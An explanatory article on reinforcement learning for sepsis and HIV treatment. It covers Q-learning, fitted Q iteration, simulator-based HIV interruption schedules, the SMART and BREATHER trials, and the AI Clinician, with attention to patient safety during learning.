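# Reinforcement learning for sepsis and HIV treatment, and why each patient's safety during learning is hard to guarantee

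## What is a treatment policy, and how can a computer learn one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to make a series of decisions from the results of earlier decisions. In medicine the decisions are treatments, and the computer learns a treatment policy, which is a rule that maps a patient's current condition to a treatment or to probabilities of several treatments. Researchers have tried to learn such policies for sepsis and HIV infection, among other conditions. Doctors treat sepsis and HIV in many steps, and a step that helps now can do damage later.

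### Two diseases that doctors treat in steps

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's out-of-control response to an infection. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, close to a third of all deaths that year. Antibiotics treat a bacterial infection but not the falling blood pressure that can leave organs short of blood. To raise blood pressure, doctors mainly use fluid, dripped into a vein, and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow blood vessels.

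The guideline panel of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about two litres for a person of 70 kilograms. If blood pressure stays low, the doctor adds a vasopressor, aiming first for a mean arterial pressure of 65 millimetres of mercury. After that, the panel accepts either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid, depending on the patient. Because too much fluid and too little both do harm, it advises frequent reassessment, so the doctor has to choose doses repeatedly.

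The effects of those doses are slow to appear. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that fluid can collect in the tissues and injure organs later, and that a death may come days after the decisions that contributed to it. They add that reaching a short-term goal, such as a certain blood pressure, may be only weakly connected with survival.

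HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune system. UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) reports that 41.0 million people were living with the virus in 2025 and 32.1 million were on antiretroviral therapy, a combination of drugs that stops the virus from multiplying. According to WHO's *HIV* (2026), 95% of people on treatment in 2025 had a suppressed viral load, meaning very little virus in the blood. But the drugs do not cure the infection, and *Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy*, a chapter of the US treatment guidelines, recommends that people start as soon as possible after diagnosis and continue indefinitely without a break.

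Treatment decisions come weeks or months apart in HIV, rather than hours apart as in sepsis, but their effects can last much longer. If the virus multiplies while a patient is taking drugs, it can become resistant to them. *Management of People With HIV and Antiretroviral Therapy Experience*, another chapter of the US guidelines, describes resistance as cumulative: once a test has found a resistance mutation, doctors should assume that the patient's virus still carries it, even if later tests miss it. A poor choice of drugs can therefore remove options many years later. Delaying treatment has lasting effects too. Some people who start with fewer than 350 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood still have not passed 500 after as long as ten years on the drugs. If a patient stops treatment, the virus may rebound and the disease may progress, so *Interruption of Antiretroviral Therapy* advises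 against stopping outside a clinical trial.

### State, action, reward and value

A treatment policy can be very simple. START, a randomized trial that reported in 2015, in effect compared two of them in 4,685 people with HIV whose CD4 counts were above 500. One policy was to start drugs at once, and the other was to wait until the count fell below 350 or a clinical reason for treatment appeared. In the first group, 42 people became seriously ill or died, compared with 96 in the second. Neither policy required a computer to devise, and the trial could compare them directly because there were only two.

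Reinforcement learning searches through far more rules than any trial could compare, so it needs a formal description of the problem. The state, $s$, summarizes the patient at one time. The action, $a$, is the treatment chosen. The reward, $r$, is a score for what follows. For sepsis, Gottesman and colleagues divided each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour blocks. They drew the state from 47 recorded features, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The actions were the 25 combinations of five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor. The reward was zero until the last block, when it was positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died.

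The value of a policy $\pi$ is the average total reward that patients would collect if doctors treated them by that policy. For patients who start in state $s$ it is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with a discount factor of 0.95 per block. About 21% of their patients died, so the average final score before discounting was 79 − 21 = 58. An average stay lasted 13 blocks, and 0.95 multiplied by itself 13 times is about 0.51. The doctors' policy, meaning the pattern of treatment found in the records, therefore had a value of roughly 30.

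As a side effect, discounting shrinks the penalty for a later death. A death after five blocks subtracts 77 points, while one after twenty subtracts only 36. A slow recovery likewise earns less than a quick one. Whoever sets the discount factor is therefore making a judgement about patients' interests, even if it looks like a technical setting.

### The Markov assumption and the Bellman equation

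Most methods also assume that the state contains everything in the patient's past that bears on what happens next. This is the Markov assumption:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This assumption means that if the computer has the present state and the present treatment, the earlier history adds nothing to its forecast of the next state. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argue that this is not restrictive in principle, since a designer can always put a summary of the history into the state. Choosing the summary is difficult. Gottesman and colleagues ask, for example, whether the state should hold the last dose of a vasopressor, the total so far, or every dose separately. In HIV, a state that held only the latest resistance test would break the assumption, because mutations found in earlier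 tests still affect which drugs will work.

The assumption makes it possible to break a long problem into single steps. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ stand for the long-run worth of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best available treatment at every step after that. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write as

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

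Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. The worth of a treatment now equals its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best treatment at the next step, averaged over the conditions the patient might be in by then. Once the computer has $Q^*$, the best policy is to give the treatment with the highest $Q^*$ value in each state.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a patient is either stable or unstable, and a doctor treats the patient twice, choosing a strong or a gentle treatment each time. The rewards and chances are the same at both steps.

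| Condition now | Treatment | Reward now | Chance of being stable at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | Strong | 5 | 20% |
| Unstable | Gentle | 3 | 80% |
| Stable | Strong | 6 | 50% |
| Stable | Gentle | 10 | 90% |

The patient arrives unstable. Judged by the immediate reward, the strong treatment wins, 5 to 3.

We can find the best plan over both steps by working backwards. At the second step, only the immediate reward counts because nothing comes afterwards, so a stable patient should get the gentle treatment, worth 10, and an unstable patient the strong treatment, worth 5. At the first step, without discounting, the strong treatment is worth 5 + (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 5) = 11, and the gentle treatment is worth 3 + (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) = 12. The gentle treatment is better over the two steps because it usually leaves the patient in a condition where the next treatment does more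 good.

The discount factor can reverse the ranking of the two treatments. The strong treatment has a discounted value of $5 + 6\gamma$ and the gentle one $3 + 9\gamma$, so the strong treatment has the higher value whenever $\gamma$ is below two thirds.

### Q-learning and fitted Q iteration

That calculation used the chances in the last column of the table. Nobody knows those chances for real patients, so a computer has to learn from examples of what happened to people.

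Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and treatment, and corrects an entry each time it receives an example. Suppose a patient in state $s$ received treatment $a$, earned reward $r$ and moved to state $s'$. The update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one example can move the entry. In the worked example, suppose the entry for gentle treatment of an unstable patient at the first step is 8, and the entries for the second step are already correct. A patient gets the gentle treatment, scores 3 and becomes stable, which points to a worth of 3 + 10 = 13. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way, from 8 to 8.5. The next patient stays unstable, which points to 3 + 5 = 8, so the entry drops to 8.45. Since four patients in five become stable, the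 entry eventually hovers around 12, the correct figure, even though the method was never given the 80% probability. Yu and colleagues state that the whole table converges to the correct values if the learning rate follows a suitable schedule and the examples include every treatment in every state, repeated without limit.

No hospital can meet that condition, and with dozens of continuous measurements per patient even the table becomes impossible, since hardly any two patients share a state. Fitted Q iteration, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits to Ernst and colleagues in 2005, replaces the table with a regression, a formula that predicts a number from a patient's measurements. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out the version that works on a fixed collection of records:

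1. Arrange the records as rows, each holding a state, the treatment given, the reward and the next state.
2. Start with an estimate $Q_0$ that is zero everywhere.
3. For each row, compute a target: the reward plus the discounted worth of the best next treatment according to the current estimate, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the target from the state and the treatment. This is the new estimate, $Q_{k+1}$.
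5. Go back to step 3, and repeat until the estimates settle or for a set number of rounds.

In the worked example without discounting, the estimates of future reward start at zero, so the first round's targets equal the immediate rewards, and the strong treatment leads for an unstable patient, 5 to 3. The second round's targets include the values learned in the first, which puts the strong treatment behind, 11 to 12. Each round adds one more step of future reward to the estimates. A sepsis stay can run to 20 blocks with a reward only at the end, so it takes about 20 rounds for the outcome to be fully reflected in the estimates for the first dose.

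*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the targets here, unlike the fixed ones in ordinary regression, come from the method's own current estimates and change from round to round, so an early error can lead to later ones. The designer also has to choose a kind of regression. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation in Intensive Care Units* (2017), which concerns when to take patients off a breathing machine, describes two common choices, neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. A neural network can keep its settings from one round to the next, whereas the trees must be regrown each round.

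### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians study this problem under the name "dynamic treatment regimes". A regime is a list of decision rules, one for each decision point, and the best regime would give the best average outcome if the whole population followed it. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) describes a form of Q-learning that fits one regression per decision, working back from the last to the first, much as in the worked example. Each rule can use the patient's whole history, so this version does not need the Markov assumption.

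Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, run the procedure on 500 simulated patients with two decisions and a single measurement before each. The resulting regime is to treat at the first decision if the measurement is below 204, and at the second if the new measurement is below 312. They also point out that even when a straight-line formula fits the last decision perfectly, choosing the better treatment there puts a bend in the targets for the decision before, which a straight line then fits badly. Flexible regressions such as trees fit the bend better, but they produce rules that are harder for a doctor to read.

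Statisticians also require two things of the data. First, every kind of patient to whom the regime might give a treatment must have had some chance of receiving it. Second, the records must contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Otherwise confounding can give a false impression of a treatment's effect. For example, a drug may look harmful because the sickest patients received the most of it. Schulte and colleagues note that a trial satisfies the second requirement by design if it randomizes each participant again at every decision point. With records of routine care, no analysis of the data alone can verify whether the requirement is met.

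### Simulators, records and live patients

A computer can learn from a simulator, from records or from patients under treatment. A simulator uses equations to predict how a patient would respond, and most work on HIV has used one based on a mathematical model of the infection. The computer can try any treatment millions of times without hurting anyone. Riachi and colleagues observe that much of reinforcement learning's success has come from games and simulated robots, where experimenting is just as easy. The resulting policy suits the simulated patient, and how well it suits a real one depends on how accurate the equations are.

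Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records, without treating patients during learning. Most sepsis work takes this approach, including the AI Clinician, a 2018 system from Imperial College London and collaborators that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses. Q-learning and fitted Q iteration suit it because they can learn about one policy from patients treated under another. But the computer cannot collect examples that the records lack. A regression will still estimate the value of a treatment that no doctor gave to a similar patient, and Riachi and colleagues warn that these estimates tend to be too high.

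In online reinforcement learning, the computer learns while its own choices are being applied, so it can fill such gaps itself through exploration, which means choosing a treatment not currently thought best, partly to learn its effect. A common method, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the treatment with the highest estimate but, with a small probability, picks one at random. If that probability were 10%, with the 25 sepsis doses and a stay of 13 decisions, about 73% of patients would receive at least one dose that the system itself rated below the best. This does no harm in a simulation, but it may harm a real patient. Gottesman and colleagues give that as the reason for working from records first, since researchers do not want to experiment with patients' lives without some evidence that a new strategy may improve on current practice.

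## How were HIV treatment policies learned, and what did patient trials show?

Reinforcement learning work on HIV began with a simulator and a problem that doctors faced in the late 1990s. Combinations of drugs could hold the virus down for years, but they were expensive and had serious side effects, and the virus could become resistant. Some doctors therefore tried structured treatment interruption, or planned periods off the drugs. A break would spare the patient side effects, and the returning virus might provoke a stronger immune response, perhaps strong enough to control the infection without drugs.

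*Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV* (Adams, Banks and colleagues, 2004) lists cases that encouraged hope of controlling the virus without continuous treatment. The "Berlin patient" interrupted treatment twice and then kept the virus under control without it. In one small study, three of six patients suppressed the virus for at least four months after stopping treatment, while others failed to contain it.

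### A model of infection with two outcomes

Adams and colleagues wanted equations that could produce both results. Their model tracks six quantities in each millilitre of blood. Two are healthy cells that HIV can infect: CD4 cells ($T_1$) and macrophages ($T_2$), another type of immune cell. Two more are the infected cells of each type ($T_1^*$ and $T_2^*$). The last two are free virus ($V$) and killer cells ($E$), the T cells that destroy infected cells. For CD4 cells the equations are

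$$\frac{dT_1}{dt} = \lambda_1 - d_1 T_1 - (1-\epsilon_1)\,k_1 V T_1$$

$$\frac{dT_1^*}{dt} = (1-\epsilon_1)\,k_1 V T_1 - \delta T_1^* - m_1 E\, T_1^*$$

The body makes new CD4 cells at a steady rate $\lambda_1$, and about 1% of them die each day. The virus infects others, faster when there is more virus and when there are more cells to infect. Infected cells die from the infection at the rate $\delta$, and killer cells destroy more of them. Macrophages follow a similar pair of equations with different constants. For the virus,

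$$\frac{dV}{dt} = (1-\epsilon_2)\,N_T\,\delta\,(T_1^* + T_2^*) - cV - (\text{virus lost in entering cells})$$

where $N_T$ is the number of virus particles that an infected cell releases, set at 100, and $c$ is the rate at which free virus disappears.

The parameters $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ represent the effects of the two drug classes. A reverse transcriptase inhibitor reduces new infections by stopping the virus from copying its genes into a form that the cell can use. In the simulations, a full dose sets $\epsilon_1$ to 0.7, which prevents 70% of new infections of CD4 cells. A protease inhibitor reduces virus production by stopping infected cells from assembling working virus. A full dose in the simulations sets $\epsilon_2$ to 0.3, which cuts production by 30%.

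The killer cells are the reason why the model has two outcomes. If $I$ stands for the total number of infected cells, their equation with the published constants is

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = 1 + \left(\frac{0.3\,I}{I+100} - \frac{0.25\,I}{I+500} - 0.1\right)E$$

The first fraction represents infected cells stimulating killer cells to multiply. The second represents the damage that a heavy infection does to the immune system, and 0.1 is the killer cells' natural death rate. Setting the bracket to zero shows that killer cells multiply only while there are between about 82 and 1,218 infected cells per millilitre. Below that range, too few infected cells are present to stimulate them, and above it, the damage outweighs the stimulation.

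| Steady state without drugs (per millilitre) | Healthy CD4 cells | Infected cells | Virus | Killer cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| High virus | 163,573 | 11,991 | 63,919 | 24 |
| Low virus | 967,839 | 82 | 415 | 353,108 |

In the high-virus state, there are ten times too many infected cells for the killer cells to multiply, so only 24 killer cells remain and the infection stays high. In the low-virus state, killer cells hold the number of infected cells at 82, which is just enough to sustain the killer cells. Both states are stable, so a patient in either one returns to it after a small disturbance. The uninfected state is unstable, so even a little virus will multiply.

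The goal of treatment in this model is therefore to move the patient from the high-virus state to the low-virus state. A well-timed schedule of drugs and breaks keeps the number of infected cells in the range where killer cells multiply, until there are enough killer cells to control the virus without drugs.

Adams and colleagues found that the model's results depend heavily on its constants. Raising the 0.3 in the killer-cell equation to 0.4 removes both the upper limit of 1,218 and the high-virus state. A patient with this higher value would control the virus without further treatment. If the virus is only a tenth as infectious, it dies out. They concluded that the same schedule may well succeed in one patient and fail in another.

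They also computed their own schedules by trying every on-off pattern of the two drugs for 30 days at a time and keeping the best. For a patient in early infection, the resulting schedule stopped both drugs permanently at around day 600. This calculation requires correct equations.

### Learning the schedule from simulated patients

Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006), in *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, set out to learn a schedule from patients' measurements alone, without giving the computer any equations. They used the Adams model in place of real patients, to generate the measurements. Every five days the computer received all six quantities and chose one of four treatments: both drugs, either one alone, or neither. It learned as follows:

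1. Thirty simulated patients start in the high-virus state and receive a randomly chosen treatment every five days for 1,000 days. That gives 200 decisions per patient, or 6,000 examples.
2. Fitted Q iteration learns a policy from the examples, using 400 rounds of regression with ensembles of 50 decision trees.
3. Thirty new patients start in the high-virus state. At each decision they receive the policy's choice with a probability of 85% and a random treatment otherwise.
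4. The new examples join the old ones, and the computer learns a new policy from all of them. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until 300 patients have supplied 60,000 examples.

The final policy kept a patient on drugs, with some breaks, for about 380 days and then stopped both drugs permanently. The patient ended up in the low-virus state. Compared with continuous treatment or no treatment, this schedule gave higher CD4 counts, less virus and many more killer cells.

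In *Machine Learning Approach to Biological Applications* (2020), Yahe Yu repeated the experiment. The policies learned after the first round rarely paused the drugs, and from about day 500 they left patients with a lot of virus and few killer cells. With the same kind of decision trees that Ernst and colleagues used, the computer needed 270 patients to learn a policy that could bring a patient to the low-virus state and keep them there without drugs. A newer kind of tree reduced this to 210.

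If researchers ran the same procedure on people, the first 30 patients would spend nearly three years on random treatment, with no drugs about a quarter of the time and a single drug about half the time. Later patients would still receive about 30 random treatment choices each. Taking one drug alone gives the virus a chance to become resistant, but the Adams model does not include resistant virus, so the simulation could not show that harm.

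### What the reward counted

Ernst and colleagues took their reward, with one weight changed, from Adams and colleagues. At each step it is

$$r = 1000\,E - 0.1\,V - 20{,}000\,\epsilon_1^2 - 2{,}000\,\epsilon_2^2$$

so killer cells earn points, while virus and drugs lose them. The sizes of the terms are very unequal. In the low-virus state without drugs, the killer cells earn about 353 million points per step. In the high-virus state the total is about 18,000. Taking both drugs costs 9,980 points, and a surge to a million virus particles per millilitre costs 100,000, as much as losing 100 killer cells out of 353,000. In practice the computer was learning to maximize the number of killer cells.

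The reward leaves out the CD4 count, which doctors use to judge a patient's risk, as well as infections, heart disease and death. The low-virus state, which counts as success, has 415 virus particles per millilitre. Recent trials use a confirmed count of 50 per millilitre as a sign that the virus has come back.

The simulator also understates how well continuous treatment works. In *Incorporating causal factors into reinforcement learning for dynamic treatment regimes in HIV*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2019) used the same equations and reward and obtained a policy of giving both drugs all the time. Their simulated patients settled at about 5,000 virus particles and 3,050 infected cells per millilitre, which was still too many infected cells for the killer cells to multiply. Modern drug combinations do much better. Treatment breaks have a big advantage in the simulator partly because its drugs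 are so weak.

The discount factor is a likely reason that the same reward led to two opposite policies. Ernst and colleagues used 0.98 for each five-day step, so a reward 100 days away kept 67% of its value. Yu, Dong and colleagues used 0.85, which leaves 4%. At that rate, spending a year building up killer cells adds little to the total discounted reward. The two studies also used different learning methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of discounting.

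Ernst and colleagues did not present their schedule as ready for patients. They pointed out that patients differ, real measurements contain errors and people do not always take their drugs as prescribed. Laboratories at the time could not separate healthy from infected CD4 cells, so doctors could not supply all the measurements the policy needed. Researchers also could not adjust the reward by trial and error on real people, as they can in a simulation.

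### The SMART interruption trial

By then a large trial had tested a form of treatment interruption on patients. Before its results came out, British and American guidelines allowed doctors to consider interruption for some people, according to HIV i-Base's *Summary of STI studies*.

*CD4+ Count-Guided Interruption of Antiretroviral Treatment* (SMART Study Group, 2006) reports the SMART trial, which compared two simple treatment policies in 5,472 people from 33 countries, all with CD4 counts above 350 per cubic millimetre. One group took drugs continuously. The other stayed off drugs until the CD4 count fell below 250, took them until it rose above 350, then stopped again. The researchers chose those thresholds based on what doctors then knew about CD4 counts and the risk of disease. They planned to follow participants for at least six years, with enough people to detect whether interrupting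 treatment reduced illness and death by 17%.

On 10 January 2006 the trial's safety board recommended ending enrolment because participants in the interruption group were at greater risk. The next day the researchers stopped enrolling and advised everyone in that group to restart treatment. Participants had been in the trial for an average of 16 months.

| Outcome | Interruption group (2,720 people) | Continuous group (2,752 people) |
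|---|---|---|
| Share of time on drugs | 33.4% | 93.7% |
| Opportunistic disease or death | 120 | 47 |
| Death from any cause | 55 | 30 |
| Major heart, kidney or liver disease | 65 | 39 |

Opportunistic diseases are infections and cancers that take hold when the immune system is weak. The rate of opportunistic disease or death was 2.6 times as high with treatment interruption as without it (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.7). There were 3.3 cases per 100 people per year instead of 1.3, or about one extra case per year for every 50 people treated with interruptions.

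People who took drugs a third of the time had more heart, kidney and liver disease. This was a surprise, because doctors had blamed the drugs for some of these problems and hoped that breaks would reduce them. Only 8% of the deaths in the trial came from opportunistic disease. Non-opportunistic cancers and heart disease were more common causes. The simulator's reward was based on the same expectation as the trial, since it subtracted points for taking drugs and had no term for diseases that might result from stopping.

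Much of the extra risk came from lower CD4 counts and higher levels of virus. Adjusting for both reduced the ratio from 2.6 to 1.5. In the first two months after randomization, the interruption group's CD4 count fell by 87 per month, and the share of the group with no more than 400 virus particles per millilitre fell from 71.8% to 6.0%. A later analysis, *Inferior Clinical Outcome of the CD4+ Cell Count-Guided Antiretroviral Treatment Interruption Strategy* (SMART Study Group, 2008), found that uncontrolled virus was associated with a higher risk even while the CD4 count stayed above 350, so a rule based only on the CD4 count would miss this risk.

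Among people who were taking drugs when they joined the trial, interrupting treatment increased the risk of disease or death most for those whose virus was already under control. Their risk was four times as high if they interrupted treatment as if they continued it, compared with 1.2 times as high for those whose virus was not under control. With interruption, both groups had almost the same rate of disease or death, about 3 per 100 people per year.

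The trial did not test the schedule learned by Ernst and colleagues. The trial's breaks were much longer, with a median of 16.8 months for the first one, and were not timed to build up killer cells, so it does not rule out that well-timed breaks might still work. But the learned schedule ends by stopping both drugs permanently, which is safe only if the patient's immune system then controls the virus. The virus returned rapidly in the trial, which suggests that such control is rare, at least when people simply stop treatment. A single set of equations in which every patient can reach control is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

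### Weekends off

Other trials have tested much shorter breaks, aiming to keep the virus suppressed throughout. *Weekends-off efavirenz-based antiretroviral therapy*, the 2016 report of the BREATHER trial, compared daily treatment with five days on and two days off in 199 people aged 8 to 24. One of their drugs, efavirenz, stays in the body for a long time. At 48 weeks the virus had returned in 6 people with weekends off and 7 with daily treatment, according to HIV i-Base's *5-on 2-off dosing is inferior to continuous ART in adolescents*. The trial showed that weekends off were non-inferior, meaning not worse than daily treatment by more than a margin chosen in advance.

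QUATUOR, a French trial in more than 600 adults, tested a weekly schedule of four days on treatment and three days off. This schedule was also non-inferior to daily treatment at 48 weeks. About half of the participants took integrase inhibitors, the drug class that includes dolutegravir, which is now part of standard treatment in most of the world.

The most recent of these trials had a less favourable result. *Short-cycle therapy (weekends-off) on dolutegravir-based antiretroviral therapy in adolescents living with HIV* (Kekitiinwa, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports on BREATHER Plus, which followed 470 people aged 12 to 19 in Kenya, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe. By 96 weeks the virus had returned in 23 people with weekends off (10%) and 11 on daily treatment (5%). The 99% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.8 to 11.5 percentage points, extending past the 8-point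 margin, so the trial could not show non-inferiority. By the usual 5% standard, weekends off were worse. There were 16 serious adverse events in the weekends-off group and 22 in the daily-treatment group.

The two BREATHER trials differed in both drugs and monitoring, and neither trial can separate the effects of the two. Doctors in the first trial measured the virus every 12 weeks, while those in BREATHER Plus received results every 6 to 12 months, as in ordinary care in the region. Frequent testing lets a doctor return a patient to daily treatment soon after the virus reappears, so the same dosing rule may be safer in a clinic that tests more often. The policy learned in the simulator relied on much more frequent measurements than either trial used, one every five days.

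As of 2026, short-cycle treatment is not widely recommended. Kekitiinwa and colleagues conclude that doctors cannot recommend weekends off dolutegravir-based treatment for adolescents whose viral load is measured only every 6 to 12 months. The US guidelines reserve longer breaks for clinical trials.

### Choosing drugs from patient records

After daily treatment without breaks became the standard, the more useful question was which drugs to give, especially when earlier ones had failed. In *Combining Kernel and Model Based Learning for HIV Therapy Selection* (2017), Parbhoo, Bogojeska and colleagues studied this question using records instead of a simulator. The records covered 32,960 people and came from EuResist, a large database of HIV treatment and virus genetics. The possible actions were the 312 most common combinations of 20 drugs.

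Their reward was closer to what an HIV doctor watches than the one in the simulator. With $V$ for the amount of virus, $T$ for the CD4 count and $M$ for the number of resistance mutations, it was

$$r = \begin{cases} -0.7\log V + 0.6\log T - 0.2\,M & \text{if the virus is detectable} \\ 5 + 0.6\log T - 0.2\,M & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

The weights in the reward are still a judgement. The bonus of 5 for undetectable virus is as large as the penalty for 25 mutations. The reward does not include side effects, illness or death.

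Parbhoo and colleagues combined two methods. The kernel method looks for earlier patients with similar treatment histories and chooses drugs on the basis of how those patients fared. A kernel is a formula that scores how alike two things are. Here it starts with the resistance mutations linked to the drugs in each treatment. For one class of drugs, the similarity between treatments $z$ and $z'$ is the number of mutations they share divided by the number linked to either:

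$$\text{sim}(z,z') = \frac{|u_z \cap u_{z'}|}{|u_z \cup u_{z'}|}$$

If one treatment is linked to mutations A, B and C and the other to B, C and D, they share two of the four mutations and score 0.5. The method averages the scores over five classes of drugs. It then compares whole histories in order, with a technique biologists use to align protein sequences. An earlier version predicted only whether a treatment would bring the virus below 400 particles per millilitre after at least 21 days. Parbhoo and colleagues changed the target to the total reward over the patient's later history.

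This works well for a patient who resembles many others but badly for someone with an unusual history. The model-based method does not need close matches. It assumes that each patient is in one of seven conditions that it cannot observe directly. It estimates the probability of each condition from test results and past treatments, and updates these estimates every six months. To choose a treatment, it simulates what might happen over the next five years. Seven conditions describe a patient only crudely, but using them may be better than comparing the patient with someone quite different.

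A random forest of 500 decision trees chooses between the two methods for each patient. Its inputs are the patient's age, sex, virus level, mutations and history, and how much the patient differs from the most similar cases. It picked the model-based method about 26% of the time, mostly for people with long treatment histories and few close matches.

The researchers estimated each policy's value on 3,000 patients whose data they had not used for learning. They used three kinds of off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform using data from patients who were treated in other ways.

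| Policy | Doubly robust | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −2.31 | −3.48 | −2.80 |
| Kernel method, immediate success | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.15 |
| Kernel method, long-term reward | 9.48 | 5.42 | 6.74 |
| Model-based method | 6.34 | 4.36 | 6.76 |
| Combination of the two | 11.47 | 12.25 | 11.23 |

The combination scored highest on all three. The gap between the two kernel methods also supports the idea that a drug choice has to be judged by its later effects. But the estimates for the long-term kernel method range from 5.42 to 9.48 for the same policy and patients, so the exact values are not very reliable. The table also has no row for the doctors' policy, so it shows that the learned policies beat random choice, which no doctor would use, but not whether they beat the treatment that patients actually received.

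### Patients as variants of one model

The Adams equations show why a policy suited to one patient may fail in another, since a small change in a constant can remove a steady state altogether. Killian, Daulton and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, built that variation into the learning. They treat all patients as variants of a shared model, in which the next state depends on a few extra numbers $w$ that belong to the individual:

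$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, w)$$

The computer cannot measure $w$. It learns the shared part from many earlier patients, then estimates $w$ for a new patient by finding the values that best explain that person's first responses to treatment. Yu, Dong and colleagues describe this as transferring knowledge between versions of a task. A new patient does not have to supply the thousands of examples that Ernst and colleagues needed from their whole group.

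Killian and colleagues tested this on simulated HIV patients with different constants. The idea is attractive for safety because it reduces the experimenting each new patient goes through. There is still risk at the start, when the computer knows least about the patient but has to choose a treatment. The idea also depends on the new patient being a variant of earlier patients. If someone carries a resistant virus that the shared model does not include, no value of $w$ will describe them correctly.

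Real HIV records are hard to share because they contain sensitive information, so Kuo and colleagues (2022) released synthetic ones in *The Health Gym*. They trained a pair of neural networks, called a generative adversarial network, on EuResist records. One network produces artificial records and the other classifies records as real or artificial, and training continues until the two kinds are hard to distinguish. Researchers can compare learning methods on this shared dataset without access to any patient's file. But the synthetic records may have the same gaps and confounding as the real ones.

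None of these projects used a learned policy to treat a patient, and no trial of a learned HIV drug policy on patients appears to have been published since. The closest this work has come to the clinic is a comparison with doctors' past decisions. Yu, Dong and colleagues describe a study by Parbhoo in which the suggestions of learned policies were reasonably close to the doctors' choices in ten years of records from 250 patients at a Johannesburg hospital. Such agreement makes a policy less alarming, but it is not evidence that patients would do better under it.

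## How were sepsis treatment policies learned from hospital records?

Intensive-care units record patients' measurements around the clock, and some hospitals have shared years of these records with researchers. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used such records to build the AI Clinician, the best-known learned policy for sepsis.

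### From hospital records to 750 states

The researchers built the system with MIMIC-III, a database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They tested it on the eICU Research Institute database, which holds more than 3.3 million admissions to 459 units across the United States, but excluded 331 of those units because of patchy records. They selected adults from both databases who had a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 on SOFA, a scale from 0 to 24 that rates failure in six organ systems. This left 17,083 admissions from Boston and 79,073 from the eICU database.

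The researchers also left out patients whose doctors seemed to have withdrawn treatment. Those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive, so the algorithm could have learned the wrong lesson from their choices.

For each Boston patient, the data ran from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The researchers cut this period into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, earlier illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. Four hours is a long time in intensive care, where blood pressure can collapse in minutes. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accept that the interval is coarse and describe it as a compromise between the data available and the need to follow sudden changes.

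Next, the computer used k-means clustering to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar patient condition. This method places 750 centre points among the data, assigns each block to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its blocks, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each group became one state, and two more states represented death and discharge.

The actions were the usual 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each meant none was given, and the other four split the nonzero recorded doses into equal-sized groups.

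| Level | Fluid (ml in four hours) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per block. Komorowski and colleagues chose long-term survival because trials have shown that improving short-term measures, such as blood pressure or urine output, can leave patients worse off.

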